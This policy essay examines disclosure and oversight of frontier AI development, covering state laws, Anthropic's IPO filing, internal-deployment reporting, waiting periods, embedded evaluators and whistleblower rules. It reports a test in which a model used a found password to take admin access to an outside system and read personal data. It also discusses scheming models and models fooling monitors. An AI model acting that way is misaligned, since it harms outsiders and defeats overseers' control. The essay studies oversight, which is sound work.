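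The state laws may also not last. IAPP reports that the White House has issued an executive order to limit the effect of state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the department would have to persuade a court that federal law or the Constitution overrides it. Congress could pre-empt the state laws directly by passing a law that replaces them. SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

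Both states can let companies follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's own if the federal rule is at least as strict, and New York would still receive copies of the reports. But if Congress adopted a weaker rule and pre-empted state law, this condition would offer no protection.

California's SB 53 overrides any local rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically concerns how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, where Anthropic has its headquarters, therefore could not adopt its own rules on that subject, as Cambridge did for recombinant DNA in 1977. A single set of state rules is simpler for companies and may make sense for dangers that reach far beyond one city. It also excludes city government, which acted first in the Cambridge case.

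### What investors learn

A company that sells shares to the public must tell investors far more than any of these laws requires it to tell the people at risk. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, contains information about internal models that SB 53 would not have required the company to publish.

Anthropic disclosed in its IPO filing that it had postponed training a new base model for more than a month while it improved its protection against the theft of model weights, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), which draws on Reuters. The filing also described test sessions, lasting between 10 and 34 hours, in which four models had reached real computer systems. In one session, an early version of a model was trying to finish an impossible task. It found a stored password,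 became an administrator of an outside organisation's system, obtained more login details, changed settings and accessed an individual's personal data.

Hindustan Times says Anthropic had not previously disclosed these incidents. That may be only partly right, because the company announced in July that its models had breached three organisations during tests, and some of the cases are probably the same. Even so, the length of the sessions and the access to personal data make the harm look more serious than a report of a breach alone would suggest. The filing does not name the organisations or the person whose data the model accessed.

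Investors also learned from the filing how important internal use is to Anthropic's plans. As thezvi, a commentator who read the filing closely, interprets it, the core of the business plan is to have AI build better AI, and Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. The company warned that a model that helps build its successor could pass on flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate", CBS News reports. New models might also arrive too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate them properly. Anthropic also said that some abilities may come to light only after deployment, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026).

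These warnings are frank but general. A company benefits from listing every conceivable danger in a prospectus, since investors who lose money will find it harder to claim that nobody warned them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, quotes the warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A reader cannot tell from this how likely Anthropic thinks such risks are, which models raise the concern or what its tests have found. thezvi even thinks that Anthropic plays down the danger in the filing to sound like a normal company.

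The financial information is much more exact. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Leaves Valuation Undecided Ahead of Nasdaq Listing* (2026) reports that an amendment of 2 November still gave no share price. On 10 November, according to IBTimes Australia, Anthropic set a range of $70 to $78 and disclosed about $900.9 billion in commitments for computing power and infrastructure, $70.7 billion of it due within a year. 凤凰网's *Anthropic最新招股文件* (2026) reports that an amendment of 17 November showed Amazon would own 14.7 per cent of the company after the offering and Google 13.7 per cent.

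A stock-market listing reduces what a company must tell New York about its owners. Under RAISE, a privately held developer must name everyone with a stake of at least 5 per cent, while a publicly traded one must name only those with at least 50 per cent. If Anthropic were listed, it would not have to name Amazon or Google on the state's form. Little information would be lost, because investors' documents already contain the figures.

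### Why materiality differs from danger

American securities law requires companies to disclose what is material to investors. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Court added that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its size in light of the company's activity as a whole.

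Size here means importance to the company. If an agent broke into a small charity's computers and caused $200,000 of damage, the charity could close, but the damage would equal only 0.00002 per cent of the roughly $1 trillion at which the top of the price range valued Anthropic. Unless the break-in revealed a wider problem, a shareholder would have no financial reason to care about it. A month's delay in training harms no outsider and may protect many, but it matters to shareholders because it can postpone revenue and help competitors. Anthropic therefore listed such delays among the risks to its business.

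However large a disaster is, shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, and a laboratory can pay no more than it has. The materiality test therefore gives too little weight to the difference between a large disaster and an enormous one, as well as to small harms that fall on outsiders.

Under both state laws, SB 53 and RAISE, a fall in share value does not count as property damage. An AI accident that cut a company's market value by $2 billion and did no other harm would therefore not meet the threshold for a catastrophe, though it would be material to investors.

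Investors can also enforce their right to information more easily. People who buy shares on the basis of a materially misleading registration statement can sue the company for their losses without proving that it meant to deceive them. RAISE gives no such right to people harmed by a model whose risks a laboratory concealed from state officials.

Anthropic's legal form makes the contrast smaller in principle. It is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit it exists to serve and "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct". Those affected could include the charity in the example. But only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce this duty, so the charity would depend on an investor to bring the case.

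Harm to outsiders becomes material when it is likely to cost the company money. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic said failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand, business and financial results. Stronger liability would make more of this harm material, because a company that expected to pay for a break-in would have more reason to tell its shareholders about it. Larger penalties for failing to report would have the same effect, because a maximum of $1 million is too small to matter to shareholders.

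## Proposals for fuller disclosure

Charnock and colleagues list questions that would make laboratories' summaries to California and New York more informative and easier to compare. Laboratories could answer some publicly and the rest in confidence.

### What laboratories could report

Their questions fall into four categories. The table gives some of the questions in shortened form, with the main risk of answering each one and a way to limit that risk.

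| Category | Sample questions | Main risk of answering | Way to limit the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Is the model related to one on sale? How does it score on tests of AI research? What share of the computing power for running models in house does it use? | Rivals learn of a new model or a change of strategy months early | Tell regulators and auditors first and publish after a short delay; give computing power only in rough terms |
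| Usage | What tasks does it do? How long does it work without human steering? What share of changes to the training process does an expert review? | Rivals learn how the company works; weak oversight attracts criticism | Publish a summary of the tasks; give trusted outsiders the details |
| Safety mitigations | What monitors the model? Have staff tried to make it fool the monitor? | Attackers, or the model itself, learn how to evade the safeguards | Publish the kinds of safeguard; tell regulators and auditors how they work and where they failed |
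| Governance | Which uses does the company forbid? Who has access? How does it respond to worrying behaviour? | A thief learns whom to target | Publish the rules; keep details of who has access confidential |

Companies already publish a little of this. OpenAI, for example, has said that its researchers used Codex, its programming agent, to monitor and debug Codex's own training.

Most commercial secrets can be published after a delay, but some figures may need to stay confidential for longer. If a company announced that it had moved much of its computing power to internal research, its rivals might feel they had to do the same. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies share such figures only with regulators, or with outsiders who have signed a confidentiality agreement.

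The proposals would also have companies report new scores on tests such as RE-Bench, which sets AI research tasks, after each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. These tests are hard to run reliably, and the best models may soon score too high for the tests to distinguish between them. The questions about human oversight should remain useful for longer, because they don't depend on the difficulty of a test.

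The paper concedes that no remedy fully protects a company's reputation. A regulator may dislike what it reads in the confidential details, but this is one of the purposes of reporting.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* similarly says developers should describe their security programmes publicly in general terms and give a designated agency the details on request. An agency could make such a request only about a model it knew existed.

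### An invented example

Suppose a laboratory sends its regulator these figures for an unreleased model:

| | January to March | April to June |
|---|---|---|
| Share of in-house computing power for running models | 15% | 40% |
| Usual time without human steering | 1 hour | 6 hours |
| Changes the model made to the training process | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Share of those changes that an expert reviewed | 90% | 60% |
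| Successful attempts by staff to make it fool its monitor | 1 of 50 | 3 of 50 |

The laboratory now relies on this model much more and checks it less. The number of its changes that nobody reviewed rose from 200 in the first quarter to 2,000 in the second. The question in Charnock and colleagues' list covers only the proportion, which would show the unreviewed share rising fourfold. A regulator also needs the total number of changes to see that unreviewed changes increased tenfold.

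The rise from one to three successful attempts to fool the monitor could easily be chance, and with only 50 attempts the true success rate in the second quarter could plausibly be anywhere between about 1 and 17 per cent. The results also do not measure how often the monitor fails in ordinary work, because they come from people who were trying to fool it. The regulator would learn more by asking what the three successes had in common and whether the laboratory had fixed the weakness.

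The drop in reviews may have an innocent explanation, for instance that most of the new changes were trivial. The figures cannot settle this, but without them the regulator would have had no reason to ask which changes went unreviewed and who decided that this was acceptable.

The public might get only a summary: "The model writes code and helps to train other models. Experts review most of its changes." If the share of changes that experts review fell from one quarter to the next but stayed above half, the second sentence would be true in both quarters, and a reader would miss the decline. The laboratory could avoid this by publishing whether each figure had risen or fallen. Its rivals would learn much less from that than from the figures themselves.

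### Conditions before internal use

A quarterly report can arrive after the harm, as it would have in the Hugging Face case. Stix and colleagues, nearly all of whom work at Apollo Research, want more done before a laboratory starts using a model internally. They focus on two dangers. A laboratory might unknowingly do AI research with a "scheming" model, one that covertly pursues its own goals. Or a company might use its models to gain economic and political power without anyone outside noticing.

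One set of proposals contains five recommendations for companies that use highly advanced models in house. Before using such a model, a company should test it for scheming and have ways to control it. It should restrict which employees can use the model and under what conditions. A board should supervise decisions about internal deployment, and a separate team should enforce the rules through monitoring and human review. Before internal use starts, the company should give cleared staff and relevant government agencies a "system card", a document describing the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Finally, companies and governments should prepare emergency plans together in case these measures fail.

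The system card would help outsiders most, because an agency would learn from it that the model exists while there was still time to object. The board and the team would help less, since the company would set them up itself. Stix and colleagues suggest that governments could offer access to energy and better security in return for transparency. This might get companies to cooperate sooner than a new law would, but a government that offers benefits in exchange for information may find it harder to require that information later.

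The recommendations draw on a review of seven other fields: biological agents and toxins, new chemicals, new pesticides, research on nuclear reactors, experimental aircraft, drugs, and medical devices. Stix and colleagues gave most attention to the first three, because their harms most resemble those of AI in how fast and far they can spread and how hard they are to reverse. Rules in these fields commonly require risk assessment and disclosure to the authorities, and limit who may handle the material.

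American law has examples of each. A laboratory that holds certain dangerous pathogens must register with the federal government, and the FBI screens the people who have access to them. A company must normally notify the Environmental Protection Agency at least 90 days before manufacturing a new chemical. It also needs a permit for large field trials of an unregistered pesticide.

The pathogen rules fit internal AI best, because they apply to possession, whether or not there is a sale. The chemical rules exempt small quantities made for research. A similar exemption for AI would leave out the use of models for a developer's own research, which worries Stix and colleagues most because a model used this way can influence every later model.

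### Amodei's waiting period

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for American legislation. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*, the first would require a company to assess the risks before it trains a new frontier model or deploys it internally, and to disclose serious incidents publicly. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), companies would share the most sensitive material with evaluators or regulators but would not have to publish it. Other principles cover compulsory testing, evaluators embedded in the companies and government power to block dangerous models.

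Before training a model, a company can only forecast the model's abilities from earlier models and show how it will protect the weights. The company can test the model itself once it is trained, before using it internally. A law that required an assessment only before training would depend on the forecast being right.

Amodei also wants a waiting period before a significantly more capable model can help improve future models. It would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could extend it. Work on alignment, security and safety would probably be exempt. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better ones. Amodei wrote that models cannot yet do this without people but may be able to "in the near future", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*.

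The effect of the wait depends on how much a new model speeds up research. Suppose a successor takes *T* days of research with the old model, the new model makes the work *s* times as fast, and the laboratory must wait *w* days before using it. If *w* is shorter than *T*, the successor takes

*w* + (*T* − *w*)/*s* days.

If *T* is 120, the results are:

| Waiting period | New model doubles the speed | New model makes research ten times as fast |
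|---|---|---|
| None | 60 days | 12 days |
| 14 days | 67 days | 25 days |
| 60 days | 90 days | 66 days |
| 90 days | 105 days | 93 days |

These numbers are invented and ignore the time a training run takes. A doubling is plausible, though. The Straits Times reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. The table shows that the wait has little effect when the speed-up is modest but a large effect when the speed-up is large. The laboratory cannot complete a generation before the wait ends, however fast the model works.

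A 60-day wait would still allow about six generations a year. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026), Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, called the proposed periods "too fast" and said nothing in the essay would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. On these figures, he is right about the starting period, so the agency's power to extend it may matter more than the choice between 60 and 90 days.

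Anthropic itself will wait only 14 days, which would allow 26 generations a year. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes the rule as experimental and says it applies to each model that "advances the frontier". Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait, and that even a short one stops a new model from immediately starting on its successor. If only one company waited 60 days, it would lose time to its rivals, which is a reason to require the longer wait by law.

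Nobody outside Anthropic can easily check the 14 days. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company also decides which work counts as safety research. If engineers used a new model to write a better tool for spotting errors in training, the tool might make the next model both safer and more capable. A law would need rules for classifying such work, and an inspector would need a log of every job that used the new model.

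A longer wait would also give officials time to read about the model. If a laboratory finishes a model on a random day and describes it in a summary at the end of the quarter, the summary would arrive within a 14-day wait about 15 per cent of the time, within a 60-day wait about two-thirds of the time, and within a 90-day wait almost always.

Anthropic's lobbying has made some specialists doubt that it will support such a law. Charlie Bullock of LawAI praised Amodei's essay but said that the only federal bill Anthropic had backed contained none of the essay's sensible proposals. According to Tech Trenches, that draft bill would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. An Anthropic policy lead later said the company would revise the bill's language on state law. Amodei argues in the essay that states should be free to go further than federal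 law in most areas. A bill based on the essay would show whether the company's lobbyists now agree with him.

### Patel's amendment

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, supports the waiting period but thinks the public should have access to the model during that time. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), he proposes that no model may help build its successor until it has been publicly available for at least 90 days. This goes further than any report because outsiders could try the model themselves.

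Patel expects laboratories to hold back more of their best models otherwise. Before a release, a company must build filters and interfaces, deal with lawyers and teach the model skills that AI research does not need, such as designing slides. This work delays the next model. He also cites a leaked letter from the investment fund Situational Awareness, which estimates that Anthropic's own use makes up roughly a third of all Claude use worldwide, up from less than a tenth in the first half of the year (quoted in AdamYedidia, 2026, *Dwarkesh on public model release*). If that estimate is right, serving customers is becoming a smaller part of what the company does with its models.

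He would let a company take as long as it needed to build safeguards before the release. He would also let the public version refuse to do frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals could not use it to improve their own models.

AdamYedidia argues partly from the premise that a model too dangerous for the public is also too dangerous to use in building its successor. He says that if a company's monitors cannot catch a customer who is making a biological weapon, they cannot be trusted to catch agents that are planting flaws in the next model. He describes his approach as taking the smaller risk before the larger one.

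This argument is persuasive for a model with goals of its own but weaker for misuse. A company could reasonably let its researchers use a model that does exactly what each user asks, yet keep it from the public. If one person in a million wanted to build a weapon, 100 million customers would include about 100 such people, while a staff of 5,000 would probably include none. Resisting thousands of determined strangers is mainly a problem of public release, which weakens Patel's claim that the problems a company must solve before public release are a subset of those it must solve before a model builds its successor.

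Patel also expects release to help outsiders find faults. Many more people would test the model, and some would publish what they found. Outsiders could also reproduce some of a laboratory's work. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts the cost of a 36-hour research run at about $1,250 at list prices, which a university could afford at least occasionally.

But the public model might differ from the one employees use. In Patel's example, Anthropic could use Mythos for AI research only if it had also released Fable, the public counterpart. Customers would then be testing Fable with its refusals and filters, while employees might use a version without them. If Fable refused to do frontier AI research, outsiders could not examine how it behaved in the work the rule covers.

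AdamYedidia supports the amendment but doubts that a trouble-free release would be strong evidence that a model could safely be used to build its successor. A copy used by a customer has no chance to corrupt the next model, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do with that chance. Outside specialists can sometimes learn more without a release. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

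Theft is a smaller problem for the amendment than misuse, because customers can use a model without receiving its weights. Running the model on cloud partners' machines does give thieves more places to attack, and competitors can copy some of its abilities by training their own models on its answers. Keeping a model private reduces these risks but does not remove them. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day in April when Anthropic announced that the model was too dangerous for the public.

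The amendment could also lead companies to release models too early. Under Amodei's rule, a laboratory can prepare its safeguards during the waiting period. Under Patel's, the 90 days begin only at release, so a laboratory that spends 45 days on safeguards must wait 135 days in total. Cutting that work to 15 days would bring its next model a month closer. A laboratory might also technically meet the rule by offering a slow, expensive version that few people use.

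An outside assessor could reduce both problems by deciding when the safeguards were ready and whether enough people had real access. For a model whose only serious danger was misuse, the law could let a large group of independent testers take the public's place. This would bring less publicity than Patel wants, but a company would not have to choose between releasing a dangerous model and giving up a fairly safe internal use.

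### Objections to disclosure in general

Disclosure can help rivals and attackers. Publishing some information and giving the rest only to officials avoids much of this risk, if the officials can keep secrets. This approach works least well for safeguards, because a description detailed enough for independent researchers to criticise may also help someone evade them. Future models may also learn from published descriptions, since developers train them on text from the web. The exact workings of a monitor should therefore stay confidential while the company relies on it.

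Disclosure might also make laboratories race faster if it shows them that they are behind. But they may race anyway because of rumours, and a reliable figure could reassure a laboratory that had overestimated its rivals. According to thezvi in *AI #196*, OpenAI published how the perplexity of its models had improved during pretraining, the main stage of training, asked other companies to do the same, and suggested using the measure to pace development. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It would be a useful common measure, though it does not show how a company supervises its models.

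A waiting period slows the laboratories that obey it more directly than reporting does. Hot Air, a partisan site hostile to Anthropic, objects that Amodei's law would bind American laboratories but not Chinese ones. Amodei answers, in thezvi's summary, that the United States has a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down. That answer depends on the size of the lead, so the agency that set the waiting period would have to keep measuring the lead. The objection has little force against confidential reports, which take staff time but do not stop research.

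Another worry is that companies will produce paperwork that nobody learns from. thezvi supports compulsory risk assessments but doesn't see how to write a requirement that a reluctant company couldn't easily game. He says that Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's law and another that it uses "for real". According to Common Dreams, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project go further, arguing that nobody can reliably determine a model's future dangers, so official review could give companies approval while they continue to act dangerously.

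Their argument is much stronger against approval than against disclosure. Officials must predict what a model will do to certify that it is safe, but if they learn that experts no longer review 40 per cent of its changes, they can ask why without predicting anything. Such figures are also harder to manipulate than general assurances, because an inspector can compare them with the company's logs. Companies should therefore have to report facts that someone could later check, and a completed report should not count as approval.

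Large companies can also bear the cost of new rules more easily than small ones. Tech Trenches argues that a company that has just raised $81 billion can afford testing, evaluators and a long wait more easily than a laboratory trying to catch up with far less money. Hot Air also reports a complaint that sample legislation from Anthropic would cover models trained with 10²⁵ operations, about a hundredth of what today's frontier models use. If so, the law would apply to companies well behind the leaders.

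A revenue threshold like California's would protect small companies. If reporting cost $10 million a year, a company with $50 million of revenue would spend a fifth of it on reports, while one just above the $500 million threshold would spend about 2 per cent. But a rich laboratory that used its models only in house could have no revenue, and would then escape most of the duties. A threshold based on what a company spends on computing power would spare small firms without exempting the most closed laboratories.

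## Inspectors and employees as sources of information

A regulator that receives figures from a laboratory has to trust them until someone checks them against the laboratory's records. Employees could do this, and so could outside inspectors if the laboratory let them in. Either group might also notice dangers that reporting forms don't cover.

### What an inspector needs

An outside inspector needs access to the models and records, the competence to understand them, independence from the company, freedom to publish, and someone who must act on the findings. Anthropic sets the first four as conditions for anyone who evaluates its most advanced models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). For Anthropic, competence includes recognising when a test has failed because the model only pretended to share its developer's aims.

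Access to a company's records is of little use to inspectors who can't analyse them. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 10,000 runs. An evaluator who reads 1,000 runs picked at random has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it happen, and needs about 30,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance. If the company picks the runs, no number is enough. Nobody can read 30,000 long transcripts by hand. In their inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

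Anthropic's list does not include a duty to act. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the company compares its evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. A bank examiner works for an authority that can issue orders and penalties, whereas a private evaluator can only publish. California's attorney general does have legal powers, and on 16 November he sued OpenAI, alleging that it developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)). The suit came four months after the attack on Hugging Face, which he calls foreseeable, and no court has tested his allegations.

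### Government institutes

American and British government institutes carried out their first joint test of an unreleased model, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in 2024. They tested its biological, cyber and software abilities, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. The institutes are now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the AI Security Institute, and OpenAI has voluntary agreements with both. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI's staff got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks online, and learned how it was built before they tried to break into the released version.

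The institutes employ security specialists and get their funding from taxpayers, so they do not lose a paying client over a harsh finding. They might lose access, though, because a company can withdraw from a voluntary agreement.

In June 2026 President Trump signed an order for a voluntary government review of certain frontier models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. He had revoked his predecessor's order on AI 17 months earlier. Goryachev, who writes about technology policy on his own website, says the testing takes place up to 30 days before release. If that is right, a company that used a model internally for six months before releasing it could wait until the last month to submit it. The review would not cover a model that was never released.

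### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with close to an employee's access. He wants them to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them.

Six METR employees now have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. Their access excludes customer data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture. Anthropic fears the architecture would leak, since evaluators may also work for its competitors. However, Clubic reports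 that the company will try to share architectural details when a question requires them. METR must also keep the team's work from its other staff, including those who work with Anthropic on different projects.

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require METR to remove passages that fall into narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. A middle tier of evaluators will be able to publish without approval but will see less than METR does.

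The right to publish was in dispute until shortly before these terms appeared. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, cites two people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. By then, more than 200 researchers had signed a letter from evaluators that asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

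METR announced that it had raised funding commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It has also accepted help from the companies it examines. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that AI companies gave it non-public access and computing credits for its early research. I think the credits matter less than the access, because even a well-funded evaluator cannot do its work if a laboratory does not invite it back. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluator Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know this privileged access "comes at a cost".

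METR and Redwood said that their report on the Hugging Face attack was influenced by a worry that companies might stop inviting evaluators in after serious incidents. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after comments from OpenAI, which redacted non-public information. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed.

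### OpenAI's assessors

Sam Altman pledged in September to match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out their terms.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for success. METR may set its own priorities and sample the records within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges the scope is narrower than METR proposed. Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months, studying whether models could covertly work against their developers. Transluce has six weeks to examine how good OpenAI's own alignment tests are, and cannot publish results about models that exist only inside the company. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers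 but will publish some findings.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the removal affects its report. The rule for interviews is stricter. When an engineer tells Apollo that a test did not cover the newest model, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Otherwise Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and that this limits its conclusions. The rule protects readers from hearsay, but it also gives OpenAI some control over facts that appear in no document Apollo can see.

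Mother Jones, whose publisher is suing OpenAI, objects that OpenAI often approves each member of the assessors' teams and chooses which staff they may speak to. thezvi, who welcomes the assessments, points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was the main purpose of the original idea. OpenAI says it worked out the procedures with the assessors to balance deep access against security and confidentiality. Those concerns could justify keeping a design secret, but they are a weaker reason for choosing whom the assessors interview, because a company is unlikely to pick the employees who most disagree with management.

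### The White House Accord

OpenAI said the assessments also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. President Trump signed the one-page accord on 29 September with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and to have an outside auditor or evaluator assess the same controls. They also agreed that a committee of independent directors would receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems (The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026)).

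Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not create a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. Trump has called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that he described the approach as corporate "self-policing". Unlike the agreements with evaluators, the Accord names someone who must act on a bad report, but that person sits on the company's board, and the report need not be made public.

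| | Government institutes | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | By agreement, mostly before a release | Close to an employee's, except for customer data, legal advice and architecture | Selected models, records and staff for a limited time | Each company settles it with its auditor |
| Competence | Government specialists | Specialists in AI risk | Specialists, each with one or two tasks | No stated standard |
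| Independence | Public bodies, but companies can withdraw | No shares in Anthropic and no financial dependence on it; Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose them and approves many team members | The company chooses its auditor |
| Who pays | Taxpayers | METR's funders; Anthropic supplies offices and equipment | METR has its own funders; OpenAI supplies tools and computing power | Not stated; presumably the company |
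| Who may edit the report | The institutes publish their own findings | Anthropic may require narrow removals | OpenAI may ask for removals and must confirm some interview evidence | Not stated; no duty to publish |
| Who must act on it | Nobody, under the voluntary agreements | Nobody outside Anthropic | Nobody outside OpenAI | A committee of the company's board |

### Audit laws in Illinois and California

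A company can end any of these arrangements by declining to renew it. Illinois's SB 315 instead provides for compulsory annual audits from 2028, which continue even if the auditor embarrassed the company the year before. But even under Anthropic's 14-day wait, a frontier laboratory could go through many generations of models between two audits, so an auditor would need records of the whole year, not just of the models running at the time of the audit.

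An annual audit also raises the problem of who hires the auditor. Companies choose and pay the firms that check their accounts, which gives those firms a reason to keep their clients happy. AB 1405, one of two Californian bills that addressed parts of this problem, proposed in its 2025 form a state register of AI auditors and a way to report auditors' misconduct. This would help to exclude incompetent or dishonest auditors, but it would not give honest ones access to laboratories.

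SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to set safety standards and certify developers that met them. Certified developers would have gained a defence against some injury claims. Losing certification would have meant losing that defence, so a bad finding would have had consequences without a new government inspectorate. However, developers could have chosen which body certified them, and a body that wanted more clients could have set easier standards. The attorney general could have withdrawn a lax body's designation, but only after discovering that its standards were too easy.

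### Cotra's objection

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the report about the Hugging Face attack, thinks the talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse". An auditor can check a company's revenue because accounting rules define revenue. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no similar rules exist for the risk of losing control of AI. Companies make no standard claims about this risk, and the claims they do make are too vague to confirm or refute. A good score on an alignment test might mean that a model is safe, or only that training taught it to do well on such tests.

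Cotra wants outsiders to work more like scientists, forming hypotheses about how a model might be dangerous, finding evidence for or against them, and publishing as much of it as possible. Rival companies could then copy safety methods closely enough to test them. Scientists outside the industry, who would suffer from a disaster but gain less from speed, could join the debate over standards. Readers could also tell a careful evaluator from one that was too friendly. Cotra accepts that trade secrets and limited time prevent complete openness. METR and Redwood's report explained their methods but omitted the instructions they gave their AI agents.

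OpenAI's agreement with Apollo states four claims for Apollo to assess: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. One documented attempt would refute the claim about internal use. The claim about tests is harder to settle, because people can disagree about what makes a test strong, and tests that find no subversion may have missed it. Companies can therefore make some checkable claims now, but these do not provide a standard measure of risk.

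Auditors can also check many facts without a science of AI risk. They can use logs to find out whether Anthropic waited 14 days before using a new model to improve its successor, or whether an expert reviewed the changes the company said an expert would review. Amodei's evaluators are supposed to do this kind of work. It would be too early for them to certify that a model is safe, but they can already check whether a company does what it promised.

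Cotra supports outside investigation, so her disagreement with the auditors is mainly about what they should produce. If she is right, OpenAI's power to remove evidence behind Apollo's conclusions is a serious limitation even if OpenAI never changes the conclusions, because without that evidence readers would have to rely on Apollo's judgment. METR has tried a compromise in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. For one review, it saw five passages missing from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tries to mark every place where a conclusion rests on evidence the public cannot see.

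### Exit agreements and the "right to warn"

Employees are competent and already have the access that evaluators must negotiate for. But they lack independence, because the company can dismiss them, and they cannot publish freely, because they have signed confidentiality agreements.

Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements also required departing employees to keep silent and let the company cancel stock options it had already granted them. Altman later said that OpenAI had removed these clauses so that staff could feel comfortable raising concerns, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. He had also said that the company never took back anyone's vested shares, but a threat that large can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out.

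In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, while no law yet covered many of the dangers that worried them. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies to allow open criticism and not to punish employees who went public after other routes had failed.

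### Whom SB 53 protects

California adopted part of this in SB 53, which protects "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The company may not punish them or silence them by contract if they report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with power to investigate or correct the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

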